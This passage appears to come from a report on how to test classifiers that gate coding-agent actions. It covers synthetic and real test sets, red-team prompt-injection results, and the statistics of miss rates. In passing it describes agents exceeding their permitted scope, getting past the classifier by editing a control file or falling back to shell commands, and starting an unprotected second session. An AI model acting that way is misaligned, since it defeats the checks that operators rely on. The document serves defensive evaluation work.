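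*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of building a synthetic set. Beno was choosing a classifier for a commercial approval product. The set has 2,643 tool calls in 106 families, each with 18 to 32 variations on one scenario, such as cleaning up a repository or deploying to production. It includes dangerous actions, harmless look-alikes, cases that nobody could decide from the call alone, and calls whose content tries to give the classifier instructions.

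GPT-6 wrote the cases and labelled each one against 28 rules, such as "permanently deletes data". Claude Opus 5.5 then relabelled them using a written rulebook, without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of labels, but this overstates how well they agreed, because most labels only record that a rule doesn't apply. They agreed on every label in 96.6% of cases, which is a better measure of how clear the cases were.

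Beno tested 22 decision models, which return a probability for each question without generating text, and two ordinary language models. Jev 1.14, one of the leading decision models, reached a recall of 98.2% when the rules included examples and counterexamples. The 42 runs in the final round made 1.43 million calls to the models and cost about $944 in total, a price at which no incident log could supply as many cases.

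The main weakness of synthetic cases is that they contain only what the writer thought of, in the form the writer chose. Beno found that the cases in an earlier round still read like test fixtures. Even in the final set, actions were shorter than those in his own agent transcripts. When he kept only the first 16 kilobytes of longer actions, 19 of 21 models lost between 9 and 39 percentage points of recall. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 20 actions, but a test of short commands could not have exposed the problem.

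Synthetic labels can also favour a classifier that has learned the labeller's habits. The examples that raised Jev's recall from 89.3% to 98.2% spelled out boundaries that the labellers had used but the one-sentence rules had left out. Opus wrote those examples without seeing the cases, but it had also done the blind relabelling. Examples written by GPT-6 generally helped less. The gain is real if the rulebook matches what the deployer wants stopped, so a person at the deploying company should read the rulebook and a sample of the labels.

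A written case must also reach the classifier in the right form, which can be difficult when the classifier reads the user's messages. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unneeded access agent defences leave open, tested auto mode on a prepared list of tool calls. When the researchers put the instruction to make a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, as one would expect if the classifier took the message as permission. They therefore moved the instruction to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the agent, and auto mode denied some of the calls.

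Even then, the agent did not issue some calls, so they never reached the classifier. Auto mode's score excludes those calls, so it covers fewer than the other defences' scores do. Submitting recorded actions straight to the classifier, as Yang and colleagues did, avoids both problems. If that is impossible, the tester should report how many cases dropped out.

### Ambiguous tasks

A tester can also write only the task and let an agent produce the dangerous actions. AmPermBench does this with deliberately vague server-administration requests. The actions come with a real session history and commands the agent chose itself. AmPermBench's score measures how well the classifier handles unclear permission, but doesn't cover clear requests or deliberate attacks.

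Task wording strongly affects how many dangerous actions a test set contains. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt included a declaration of consent. The agent overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the declaration and 17.1% without it. These figures measure the agent's behaviour, not any classifier's recall, but a tester who removes such a declaration to get more dangerous actions also removes evidence that the classifier could have used. Testers should therefore take task wording from real requests where possible and publish it with the results.

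These tests take more work to build than a list of commands, because each task needs a reference answer and a working environment. It is also hard to predict how many out-of-scope actions the tasks will produce. On AmPermBench, Yang and colleagues got 84 from Codex and only 24 from Claude Code. Each classifier judged only the actions its own agent proposed, so the products' miss rates are not directly comparable. Giving every classifier the same actions would fix that, but some of them would be actions that the product's own agent would never propose.

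Some task-based tests count harmful outcomes instead of classifier errors. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, in which the obvious way to meet a programming request causes harm. The tasks cover hostile instructions in project files, mistakes by the agent, and explicit requests that the state of the project makes dangerous. With auto mode on, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm.

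When nothing checked the agent's commands, only 19.7% of tasks ended in harm. Most tasks therefore had no harm for a classifier to prevent, so that result does not mean a recall of 85%. Auto mode reduced harmful outcomes by about a quarter compared with leaving commands unchecked. This comparison is approximate because the two runs used different agent programs, and Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of an Anthropic model.

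### Attacks written by outsiders

Developers tend to test for the failures they already know about. Anthropic acknowledges in its September system card that external evaluators, rather than its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents involving its models. Before release, developers can hire outsiders to attack the classifier and find failures they did not anticipate.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week pilot on auto mode for Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, using three datasets that covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

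The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on, so 7% is not purely a result on unseen cases. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the new rate would be:

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 8%

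The improvement therefore appears to hold for new attacks, which is the most valuable result of the pilot. Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the strengthened classifier, so part of the gain could come from blocking more actions of every kind. Anthropic also cautions that Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, and that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate on real traffic.

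Outside testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. That rate depends on the agent as well as the classifier, because an agent that ignores the attack never proposes the dangerous action. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The agents resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the test could barely measure the classifier.

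The same test was more informative about Codex. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when the agent had full access and in 5.83% with Auto-review on, so the sandbox and reviewer together prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is compatible with the 99.3% recall OpenAI reported on its own synthetic injections, because Trajectory Labs used different attacks and counted completed harm. Some harmful steps may also have stayed inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

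An attack success rate also depends on the attacker's strength. The September system card reports two tests of Claude Fable 5.1 on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The only added safeguard was a set of probes that scan what the agent reads, so the results don't measure the classifier that checks its actions. One automated attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts, and a stronger version that had trained for longer succeeded in 12.80%. The stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 18 for the weaker one.

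Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security for this reason. The attacks in its browser test came from trials against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded against Fable 5.1. With auto mode on, none did. But auto mode combines the probes with the action classifier, so the result doesn't show which of them stopped the attacks. An attacker who had practised against the current system might also have done better.

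In the coding test with the weaker attacker, another safety filter redirected 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The score reported for Fable 5.1 therefore mostly describes Opus 4.8. Testers should log which model answered each request.

### The harmless half

The harmless cases should be a random sample of the real actions that reach the classifier, because the false-alarm rate depends on the work people do. Anthropic used 10,000 tool calls by its employees. The first stage blocked 8.5% of them, and the full system blocked 0.4%, or about 40 calls. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but the full system also missed more dangerous actions than the first stage alone.

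The sample must leave out actions that the classifier never sees. For the same system, Trębacz and colleagues report approval rates of 99.1% for requests to leave the sandbox and 99.93% for all actions. Both rates count the same denials, but the second also counts actions that the classifier never sees. The denominator for a false-alarm rate should therefore include only requests to leave the sandbox.

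A sample of the deployer's own traffic makes a better test set than the developer's traffic. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in, and administrators must list any other storage, servers or services that belong to the organisation. Until it makes that list, a company that moves data among many internal systems could get far more false alarms than Anthropic did. The deployer should therefore run the sample through the classifier with the company's real settings.

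Real traffic can include dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten, and any that the classifier blocks will look like false alarms if the whole sample is assumed to be harmless. Reading Anthropic's 40 or so blocked calls would be enough to find the dangerous ones among them.

This problem is worse in OpenAI's usability test. Trębacz and colleagues measured how often Auto-review accepted requests that users had approved, which treats every approval as correct. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March and 97% by August, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Some of the approved requests in OpenAI's test were probably dangerous ones that a hurried user let through.

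For example, suppose users approved 1,000 requests and Auto-review denied 9 of them. Suppose also that 3 of the 9 denied requests and 5 of the 991 accepted ones were dangerous. The test would count all 9 denials as errors, including the 3 correct ones, and all 991 acceptances as successes, including the 5 dangerous ones, so a reviewer that accepted everything would score 100%.

To fix this, people who took no part in the sessions should relabel every denied request and a random sample of the accepted ones, judging each against the written definition. They need to see the session up to the request but not the user's answer. The denied requests need relabeling too, because some of them were harmless actions that the user didn't want.

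Most harmless actions in a random sample are obviously harmless, so an overall false-alarm rate of 0.4% could hide a much higher rate on, for example, deletions that the user asked for. Testers can add harmless actions that look dangerous and report those results separately. Beno's include trial runs that delete nothing, moves to the trash, and notes that quote a deletion command. Jev interrupted 4.8% of Beno's 252 harmless actions, which is twelve times Anthropic's rate. The difference doesn't indicate a worse classifier, because so many of Beno's cases were designed to cause mistakes.

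Wu and colleagues go further and give each dangerous task a safe twin. The command `make clean`, for instance, runs whatever instructions a project's build file contains, so it may delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another. In each of 102 such pairs, the request and the command were identical and only the code behind the command differed. Auto mode blocked few commands in either group. It blocked only 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A test on random traffic would have shown the low false-alarm rate without revealing that auto mode could not tell safe commands from dangerous ones.

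Combining the two halves of the test set to calculate precision gives a meaningless number. Anthropic's classifier caught 43 of the 52 dangerous actions and wrongly blocked about 40 of the 10,000 real calls, which would make its precision 52%. But the 52 came from a special search, not from the same 10,000 calls. With 520 dangerous actions and the same error rates, precision would be 92%.

### Tuning and sealed test sets

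Anthropic adjusted the first stage of its classifier until it had higher recall than the second, using the same set of real oversteps for tuning and scoring. It also compared different classifier inputs on its overeagerness test set, and left out the agent's messages and tool results partly because including them made performance on that set worse.

These are sensible ways to develop a classifier, but they make its score too favourable. Suppose ten versions of a prompt each have a true miss rate of 17% and make independent errors. On 52 cases, the best of the ten will on average miss only about 5, or 9%, by luck. Real versions of one prompt make similar errors, so the effect would be smaller. It could distort Anthropic's 6.6% figure for the first stage most, and probably distorts the 17% for the full system less. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to stop the classifier from misjudging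 consent, but found no fix that did more good than harm. The choice of inputs, however, affected both stages.

To avoid this, testers should divide the cases into two parts before anyone runs the classifier. Developers can use one part freely, but the other stays sealed until the classifier, its instructions and its threshold are final. Beno put 62 families of cases in the development part and 44 in the sealed part, and never split a family between them. Splitting a family would have let a developer tune the classifier on one version of a scenario and then score it on a near copy. For recorded incidents, all the actions from one session should likewise go in the same part.

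Beno also recorded a hash of the sealed file, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits it. The hash can show whether anyone altered the cases after seeing the results, but not whether anyone read them, so someone outside the development team should hold the file. This matters more now that AI agents run many of the experiments, since an agent with access to the folder may open the file. Beno kept the agent that managed his study from opening the sealed cases.

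A sealed set becomes less useful each time developers see a score and change the classifier in response, because they learn a little about the cases. Beno therefore had 16 new scenarios written after his first studies. Jev's recall was 95.6% on these, compared with 98.2% on the original sealed set. He later used the new scenarios again to compare two versions of the rules, and described that comparison as exploratory because he had already evaluated models on them. A deployer can open one fresh set for each major release and then move it to the development part.

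Fifty-two incidents are too few to divide in half. It would be better to let the developers use all of them and score the finished classifier on incidents that occur afterwards, since the developers can't have tuned it on those.

### Reading the published results together

Each result in the table is the share of dangerous cases that got through, so lower is better. The percentages are based on different cases, as shown in the last column.

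| Evaluation | Dangerous cases | Got through | Unit counted |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real oversteps | 17% | actions |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic leaks | 5.7% | actions |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | synthetic oversteps | 9.7% | cases |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% (three categories), 9.8% (all) | cases |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | MonitoringBench, hard version | 3.9% | sessions with no denial |
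| Anthropic, August (Apollo) | synthetic attacks in real sessions | 12% before changes, 7% after | attacks |
| Anthropic, August (Trajectory Labs) | 72 injection scenarios | 0% (auto mode), 5.83% (Auto-review) | successful attempts |
| Anthropic, September | 110 browser scenarios | 0% to 0.09%, by model | successful attempts |
| Wu and colleagues | 682 tasks with a hazard | 14.8% | tasks ending in harm |
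| Wu and colleagues | 102 tasks with hidden harm | 62.7% | tasks ending in harm |
| Beno, Jev 1.14 | 44 sealed families | 1.8% | rule violations |
| Beno, Jev 1.14 | 16 newer families | 4.4% | rule violations |

Measured miss rates for auto mode range from 0% to 62.7%, and they could all be correct. Anthropic measured 17% and 5.7% on the same system in the same month, so changing the test cases was enough to triple the miss rate. The August tests used a later version, and Wu and colleagues used a substitute model. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands the researchers planted.

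Other differences come from the units being counted. Beno counts each broken rule separately, so a command that breaks two rules can add one catch and one miss. When whole actions are counted instead, the seven leading models in his study left only 0.5% to 1.3% of dangerous actions entirely unflagged. Harm that the agent avoided without help lowers the results for attempts and tasks, and harm from actions that no classifier saw raises them.

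OpenAI's 9.7% on oversteps is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but the figures can't be used to rank the two classifiers because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. Comparing their recall would require testing both on the same cases, with the same information.

A deployer who wants a single miss rate has to decide how common each kind of dangerous action will be:

overall miss rate = sum of (share of each kind × miss rate for that kind)

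With Anthropic's March figures, the overall miss rate is about 15% if 80% of the dangerous actions are oversteps and 20% are leaks (0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 5.7%), and about 8% if the shares are reversed. A test set that contains mostly leaks will produce the lower figure even if the deployer's agents mostly overstep, so the results for each kind should stay separate until the deployer has some evidence about the actual mix.

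## How much a test result proves

Anthropic's classifier missed 9 of the 52 real oversteps (17%) in its March test. It might have missed 6 or 13 of a different 52 oversteps of the same kind. A miss rate from a small test is an estimate, and a deployer needs to know how far the true rate could be from it.

### Nine misses in 52

The usual measure is a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. Several methods exist. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared them in simulations of small AI evaluations and recommends the Wilson interval for results that are either pass or fail. If p is the observed miss rate, n is the number of dangerous cases and z is 1.96, the interval is:

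(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 misses in 52, this gives (0.173 + 0.037 ± 0.109) / 1.074, or 9.4% to 29.7%. The classifier's recall on such cases could plausibly be from 70% to 91%. That is enough to reject a claim of 95% recall, but a deployer who needs 80% still can't tell whether the classifier is good enough.

The Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval is slightly wider, at 8.2% to 30.3%. Its lower end is the miss rate at which nine or more misses would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which nine or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. If the cases are independent, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, so it suits a cautious deployer.

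The textbook formula for a confidence interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is a poor choice here. If a classifier misses none of 52 cases, the formula gives a miss rate of 0% plus or minus 0%, which wrongly implies that the classifier is certain to be perfect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that with high recall and fewer than 50 cases, the formula's "95%" intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws cases from the test set and recalculates the rate, has the same problem, because redrawing from a set with no misses never produces one. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 cases.

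The other results from Anthropic's March test are much more precise. The Wilson interval is 0.3% to 0.5% for the false-alarm rate on 10,000 real calls, and 4.4% to 7.3% for the miss rate on 1,000 synthetic leaks. The second interval doesn't overlap with the one for real oversteps, so the difference between the miss rates, 17% on real oversteps and 5.7% on synthetic leaks, is probably not due to chance. But the intervals don't account for oversteps that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate on real oversteps could still be above 30%.

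Readers also need to know what the testers counted to calculate an interval. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate on the same 52 oversteps is probably an average over several runs, for example 24 misses in seven runs (364 verdicts). Treating those verdicts as 364 separate cases gives an interval of 4.5% to 9.6%, while a 6.6% miss rate on 52 cases gives 2.4% to 16.7%. A report should therefore give the number of misses, cases and runs as well as the percentage.

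### When the test finds no misses

Suppose a classifier flags every dangerous case in a test. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of that happening with n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still plausible is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

By a shortcut called the rule of three, a tester who finds no misses in 100 cases can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3%. This bound is one-sided because the deployer only needs to know that recall is high enough.

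The same equation gives the number of cases needed to support a claim. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* applies it to manufactured parts and shows that 299 parts must be tested with no failures to show that at most 1% are defective. If only 100 parts were tested, a batch with a 1% defect rate would still pass about 37% of the time.

Testers can allow one or two misses if they use more cases. The table shows how many dangerous cases a test needs to support each claim with 95% confidence.

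| Claim to support | No misses | At most 1 miss | At most 2 misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recall of at least 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Recall of at least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Recall of at least 98% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| Recall of at least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Larger tests are less likely to fail a good classifier. A classifier with a true recall of 99% would pass the smallest test for 95% recall, which requires catching all 59 cases, only 55% of the time. It would pass the 93-case test 76% of the time and the 124-case test 87% of the time.

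Testers must choose the number of allowed misses before they start. Suppose a team plans for 59 cases, sees one miss, and then adds 34 cases so that it can use the 93-case rule. A classifier with a true recall of exactly 95% has a 4.8% chance of passing at 59 cases and another 2.6% chance of passing after the extension. Its total chance of passing is 7.5%, above the 5% the team would report, and would grow with every further extension.

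These counts are for showing that recall is above a minimum. Estimating recall itself takes more cases. If recall is about 90%, Anglin's tables give 145 dangerous cases for a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points, and 562 for plus or minus 2.5 points. Harmless cases don't count towards either number. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample would need about 145,000 actions to contain 145 dangerous ones.

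### Ten attempts at the same attack

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation of auto mode, none of the 720 attacks succeeded, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/720, or about 0.4%, on the success rate. But the 720 attacks were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If an attack that fails once always fails, the other nine runs add no information, and the limit is 3/72, or about 4%.

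The true limit depends on how similar the runs of one scenario are. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if all runs of a scenario end the same way. Anglin gives a standard formula for the resulting loss of information, where B is the number of runs per scenario:

effective number of cases = total attempts / (1 + ρ(B − 1))

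| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Effective number of cases | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

Every attempt in the auto mode results failed, so there is no variation from which to estimate ρ and no way to tell from them which row applies. The cautious choice is to count only scenarios.

In the same evaluation, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. Those successes could have come from as few as 5 scenarios or as many as 42. The 95% interval is 4.3% to 7.8% if all the attacks were independent, and 2.3% to 13.8% if each scenario counts as one case. Publishing the number of successes for each scenario would let readers choose between the two intervals.

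The right limit also depends on whether the question is about a system's performance on the fixed items in a test or on the wider population of similar items. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes the two. The 720 failures are good evidence that the average success rate across these 72 scenarios is low. But a deployer wants to know about other attacks, and for that the number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs. Even within the test, ten runs are weak evidence about any one scenario, since an attack that works 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row.

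The 4% limit also applies only to attacks like the ones tested. Trajectory Labs optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the published comparison, and delivered them through its own browser connection, without the protections in Anthropic's or OpenAI's browser extensions.

The limit on attack success also provides almost no evidence about auto mode's recall. If the 0.09% success rate with permission checks off covers the same three models, it represents about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. A safeguard with a recall of only 22% would stop both attacks about 5% of the time.

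Allowing for clustering can widen a confidence interval a lot or hardly at all. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing games, allowing for trials that shared a prompt, a game and a history made the intervals for individual models about four times as wide. In the AmPermBench study, Ji and colleagues allowed for several actions coming from the same prompt and got a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4% for auto mode's overall miss rate of 81.0%. Treating the 142 unsafe actions as independent gives nearly the same interval, 73.7% to 86.6%.

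But all those prompts belong to only four kinds of task, with miss rates of 53%, 75%, 77% and 93%. The narrow interval is reasonable for more prompts of those four kinds. An estimate for a fifth kind would be based on effectively only four observations, which vary widely.

Testers should therefore group cases by what they share, such as the session, scenario or template that produced them. *Position* (2025), a paper on small evaluations of language models, found that the usual normal-approximation intervals were unreliable on small sets even when corrected for clustering. Anglin recommends putting the effective number of cases into the Wilson formula, reducing that number further when there are few groups. Suppose Anthropic's 52 oversteps came in pairs from 26 sessions, with a correlation of 0.3 within each pair. The effective number of cases would be 52/1.3 = 40, and the interval would widen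 from 9–30% to about 9–32% before any further reduction.

### The same action, a different verdict

A language model can also give different verdicts on the same action. In three runs by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions, so at least six actions received different verdicts in different runs. Codex varied less, missing 17 and 22 of the same 84 actions in two runs with the permitted scope stated.

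A tester who runs the classifier once before a change and once after could mistake this variation for an effect of the change. If the first run gives 16 misses and the second gives 10, a prompt edit that had no effect will seem to have cut the miss rate by more than a third.

Running every case several times and averaging the results reduces this noise, but can't replace new cases. With 52 cases and a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts on the same case, the formula for the effective number of cases gives about 87 independent cases for five runs of each case and about 99 for 20 runs. More runs can't raise the total above 52/0.5 = 104. Once each case has had a few runs, the tester's time is better spent finding new incidents.

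The average should be over single verdicts, because the classifier judges each action only once in live use. A majority vote of five runs would measure a different and probably steadier system. The results for individual cases are also worth keeping. An action the classifier misses in every run points to a consistent mistake, while one it misses half the time may get through if the agent tries again.

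### Comparing two classifiers

Suppose classifier A misses 9 of 52 dangerous actions and classifier B misses 4 of the same 52. McNemar's test is a better way to compare them than the separate confidence intervals for their miss rates, 9–30% and 3–18%, because the intervals don't account for both classifiers having judged the same actions. The test uses only the actions on which the classifiers disagree, since an action that both catch or both miss can't show which is better.

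| | B flags | B misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| A flags | 41 | 2 |
| A misses | 7 | 2 |

The classifiers disagree on nine actions, and B is right about seven of them. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 2, in either direction, is:

2 × (1 + 9 + 36) / 2⁹ = 0.18

The numbers in brackets are how many ways nine tosses can produce zero, one and two heads. Two equally good classifiers would differ by at least this much 18% of the time, so the test doesn't establish that B is better, even though its miss rate is less than half of A's.

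The result would be closer to the usual 5% cutoff if B had caught everything that A caught. The classifiers would then disagree on five actions, all in B's favour, and the chance would be 2/2⁵, or 6.25%. Arawjo recommends a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and gives 3.1%. The two versions fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, so testers should choose one in advance. The exact version needs at least six disagreements to reach significance, even if all of them favour the same classifier.

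The size of the test matters just as much for Apollo Research's results on auto mode. Anthropic gives the percentages in its announcement but not the number of attacks. If Apollo used 100 new attacks and the miss rate on them started at 12%, about 6 verdicts improved after the changes and 2 got worse, which could easily be luck (p = 0.29). With 500 attacks, about 30 would have improved and 9 would have got worse, which is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001).

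McNemar's test does not account for variation between runs, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge about their own comparisons. If exactly six verdicts changed between the runs with 10 and 16 misses, all six would have changed in the same direction, and the exact test would give p = 0.03, a significant difference between two runs of the same classifier. Testers can avoid this by running both classifiers several times and comparing their average miss rates on each case. Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for numerical scores like these.

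Testers should run the same test on false alarms, in case the better classifier simply flags more of everything.

### Severe actions need their own sample

A large test can still contain too few severe cases. If 10 of the 52 oversteps were severe and the classifier caught all 10, the miss rate for severe actions could still be as high as 26%. The other 42 cases don't help much, because a classifier may treat severe actions differently. Drug researchers have a similar problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also works within subgroups, such as an age group. There, n is the number of people in the subgroup, so the limit is higher than for the whole trial.

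Ji and colleagues' results for low-impact and high-impact settings show how quickly the evidence thins out when testers divide a sample.

| Setting | Miss rate (95% interval) | False-alarm rate (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low impact | 88.1% (79.7–95.2%) | 9.2% (3.0–16.9%) |
| High impact | 74.7% (64.5–84.3%) | 34.8% (21.2–48.9%) |

The false-alarm intervals don't overlap, so auto mode almost certainly blocked more authorised actions in the high-impact settings. The evidence that it also missed fewer unsafe actions there is weaker. The intervals for missed actions overlap, which doesn't rule out a real difference, and a standard test that treats all the actions as independent gives p = 0.04. But several actions came from the same prompts, which weakens that result. Ji and colleagues also describe these comparisons as exploratory because they didn't design the benchmark to be large enough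 to support them.

A tester who wants to show at least 95% recall for three grades of severity therefore needs 59 cases in each grade, or 177 in total, with no misses. Each claim still has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 14%. Keeping the combined risk below 5% takes 80 cases per grade. If that is too many, the severe grade should get most of the cases, and the tester can accept a weaker claim about minor actions. To calculate overall recall, the tester must then weight each grade by how common it is in real use.

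## Finding out why dangerous actions get through

To lower the miss rate, a tester should find the cause of each miss before anyone changes the system, because the right fix depends on the cause. If an agent deletes files through a tool that the classifier never checks, a better classifier won't catch the deletion. Sending the classifier more actions won't help if it already checks the deletion but wrongly classifies it as something the user agreed to.

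To find out why the classifier missed a dangerous action, the tester needs a full record of what the classifier received, its verdict, and its reasons. The tester can then resubmit the action without executing it, changing one thing at a time, as Yang and colleagues did. Verdicts on the same input vary, so the tester needs to submit both the original and the changed version several times.

The labels that record whether a task ended in harm need checking before the classifier does. Wu and colleagues audited the automatic rules that assign these labels in SABER, and found that the rules had counted a search for the text "scp" as running `scp`, a program that copies files between machines. Correcting such errors lowered the share of tasks counted as harmful from 22.9% to 19.7% for an agent with no approval step. They applied the corrected rules to every system they tested to avoid favouring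 one of them.

Most genuine misses fit one of five causes.

| Cause | Test that reveals it | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier read the action | Look for a verdict in the log | Narrow the standing rules, or send that type of action to the classifier |
| The classifier lacked a fact | Add the fact and resubmit | Supply that fact every time |
| It misread consent | Remove the words it took as consent and resubmit | Require consent that names the operation and its target |
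| It judged the action unauthorised but minor | Compare its ratings with its verdict | Change the rule that combines the ratings |
| The harm built up over several steps | Submit the steps as one action | Track effects across steps, or review the accumulated changes |

Yang and colleagues sorted the 26 misses that remained after they stated the permitted scope in each request. Six depended on facts that appeared only in tool outputs, and in seven the classifier approved an action because it seemed low-risk or reversible. Three were commands that changed nothing, so they were arguably not dangerous. The researchers couldn't explain the other ten, all from Codex, because they hadn't saved the classifier's full reasons.

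### Actions the classifier never read

A test can measure reach only if it also records the actions that skip the classifier, as AmPermBench does. Ji and colleagues built it from four kinds of server work: deleting old Git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. They wrote 32 requests for each kind, varying the wording, the number of objects the request could cover and the impact of a mistake. The most explicit requests name one job to cancel, while the vaguest say only that a stale job "could use attention". Each environment also contains similar objects that the agent must leave alone, such as another person's jobs.

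Claude Code ran the requests in isolated containers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and stand-ins for the usual command-line programs. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were dangerous because they went beyond the permitted objects. Auto mode blocked 27 of the dangerous actions and let 115 through, so the whole system missed 81% of them.

| Task | Dangerous actions | Skipped the classifier | Read and passed | Blocked |
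|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 49 | 29 | 6 |
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Deleting branches | 22 | 0 | 17 | 5 |
| Restarting services | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 142 | 51 | 64 | 27 |

The classifier read 91 of the 142 dangerous actions (a reach of 64%) and flagged 27 of those 91 (a recall of 30%). Auto mode therefore blocked 19% of the dangerous actions, which is reach multiplied by recall.

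All 51 actions that skipped the classifier were file edits. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it opened `objects.json`, a file in the project folder that listed the stored files, and removed that file's entry. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder, and reviewing them later gives little protection if an edit takes effect at once. Ji and colleagues confirmed the cause from the logs, which recorded these edits as allowed but contained no matching call to the classifier.

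If the classifier had read all 142 actions with the same recall, it would still have blocked only about 42 of them, or 30%. A perfect classifier with the original reach would have blocked 64% overall, but only 35 of the 84 dangerous actions for stored files.

The share of file edits is partly due to the test's design, since editing a local list doesn't normally delete anything from a real storage service. But many companies keep files that control their servers, permissions or data pipelines, and editing one can have the same effect as running a command. Before relying on auto mode, a deployer should find out which files in the project folder control systems outside it.

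Agents also get around restrictions by using the shell when a built-in tool is blocked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, restrictions on built-in tools didn't cover shell commands, so an agent that couldn't open a file with the read tool could print it with `cat`. In 52, filters judged a command by its text, so a filter that blocked `rm`, the usual delete command, wouldn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file. These counts overlap and come from problems that people chose to report, so they show which gaps exist but not how common each one is.

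Users create further gaps with standing rules. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. The share was rising by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks turned off.

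Auto mode suspends the broad rules for unrestricted shell access, for script interpreters such as Python, Node and Ruby, and for package managers' "run" commands. Narrower rules, such as one for a code formatter, stay active. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of broad rules is bound to be incomplete, so a rule for another program that can run arbitrary code may also stay active. The suspended rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

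Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file with a rule that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, so an agent could start a second Codex session without the usual protections.

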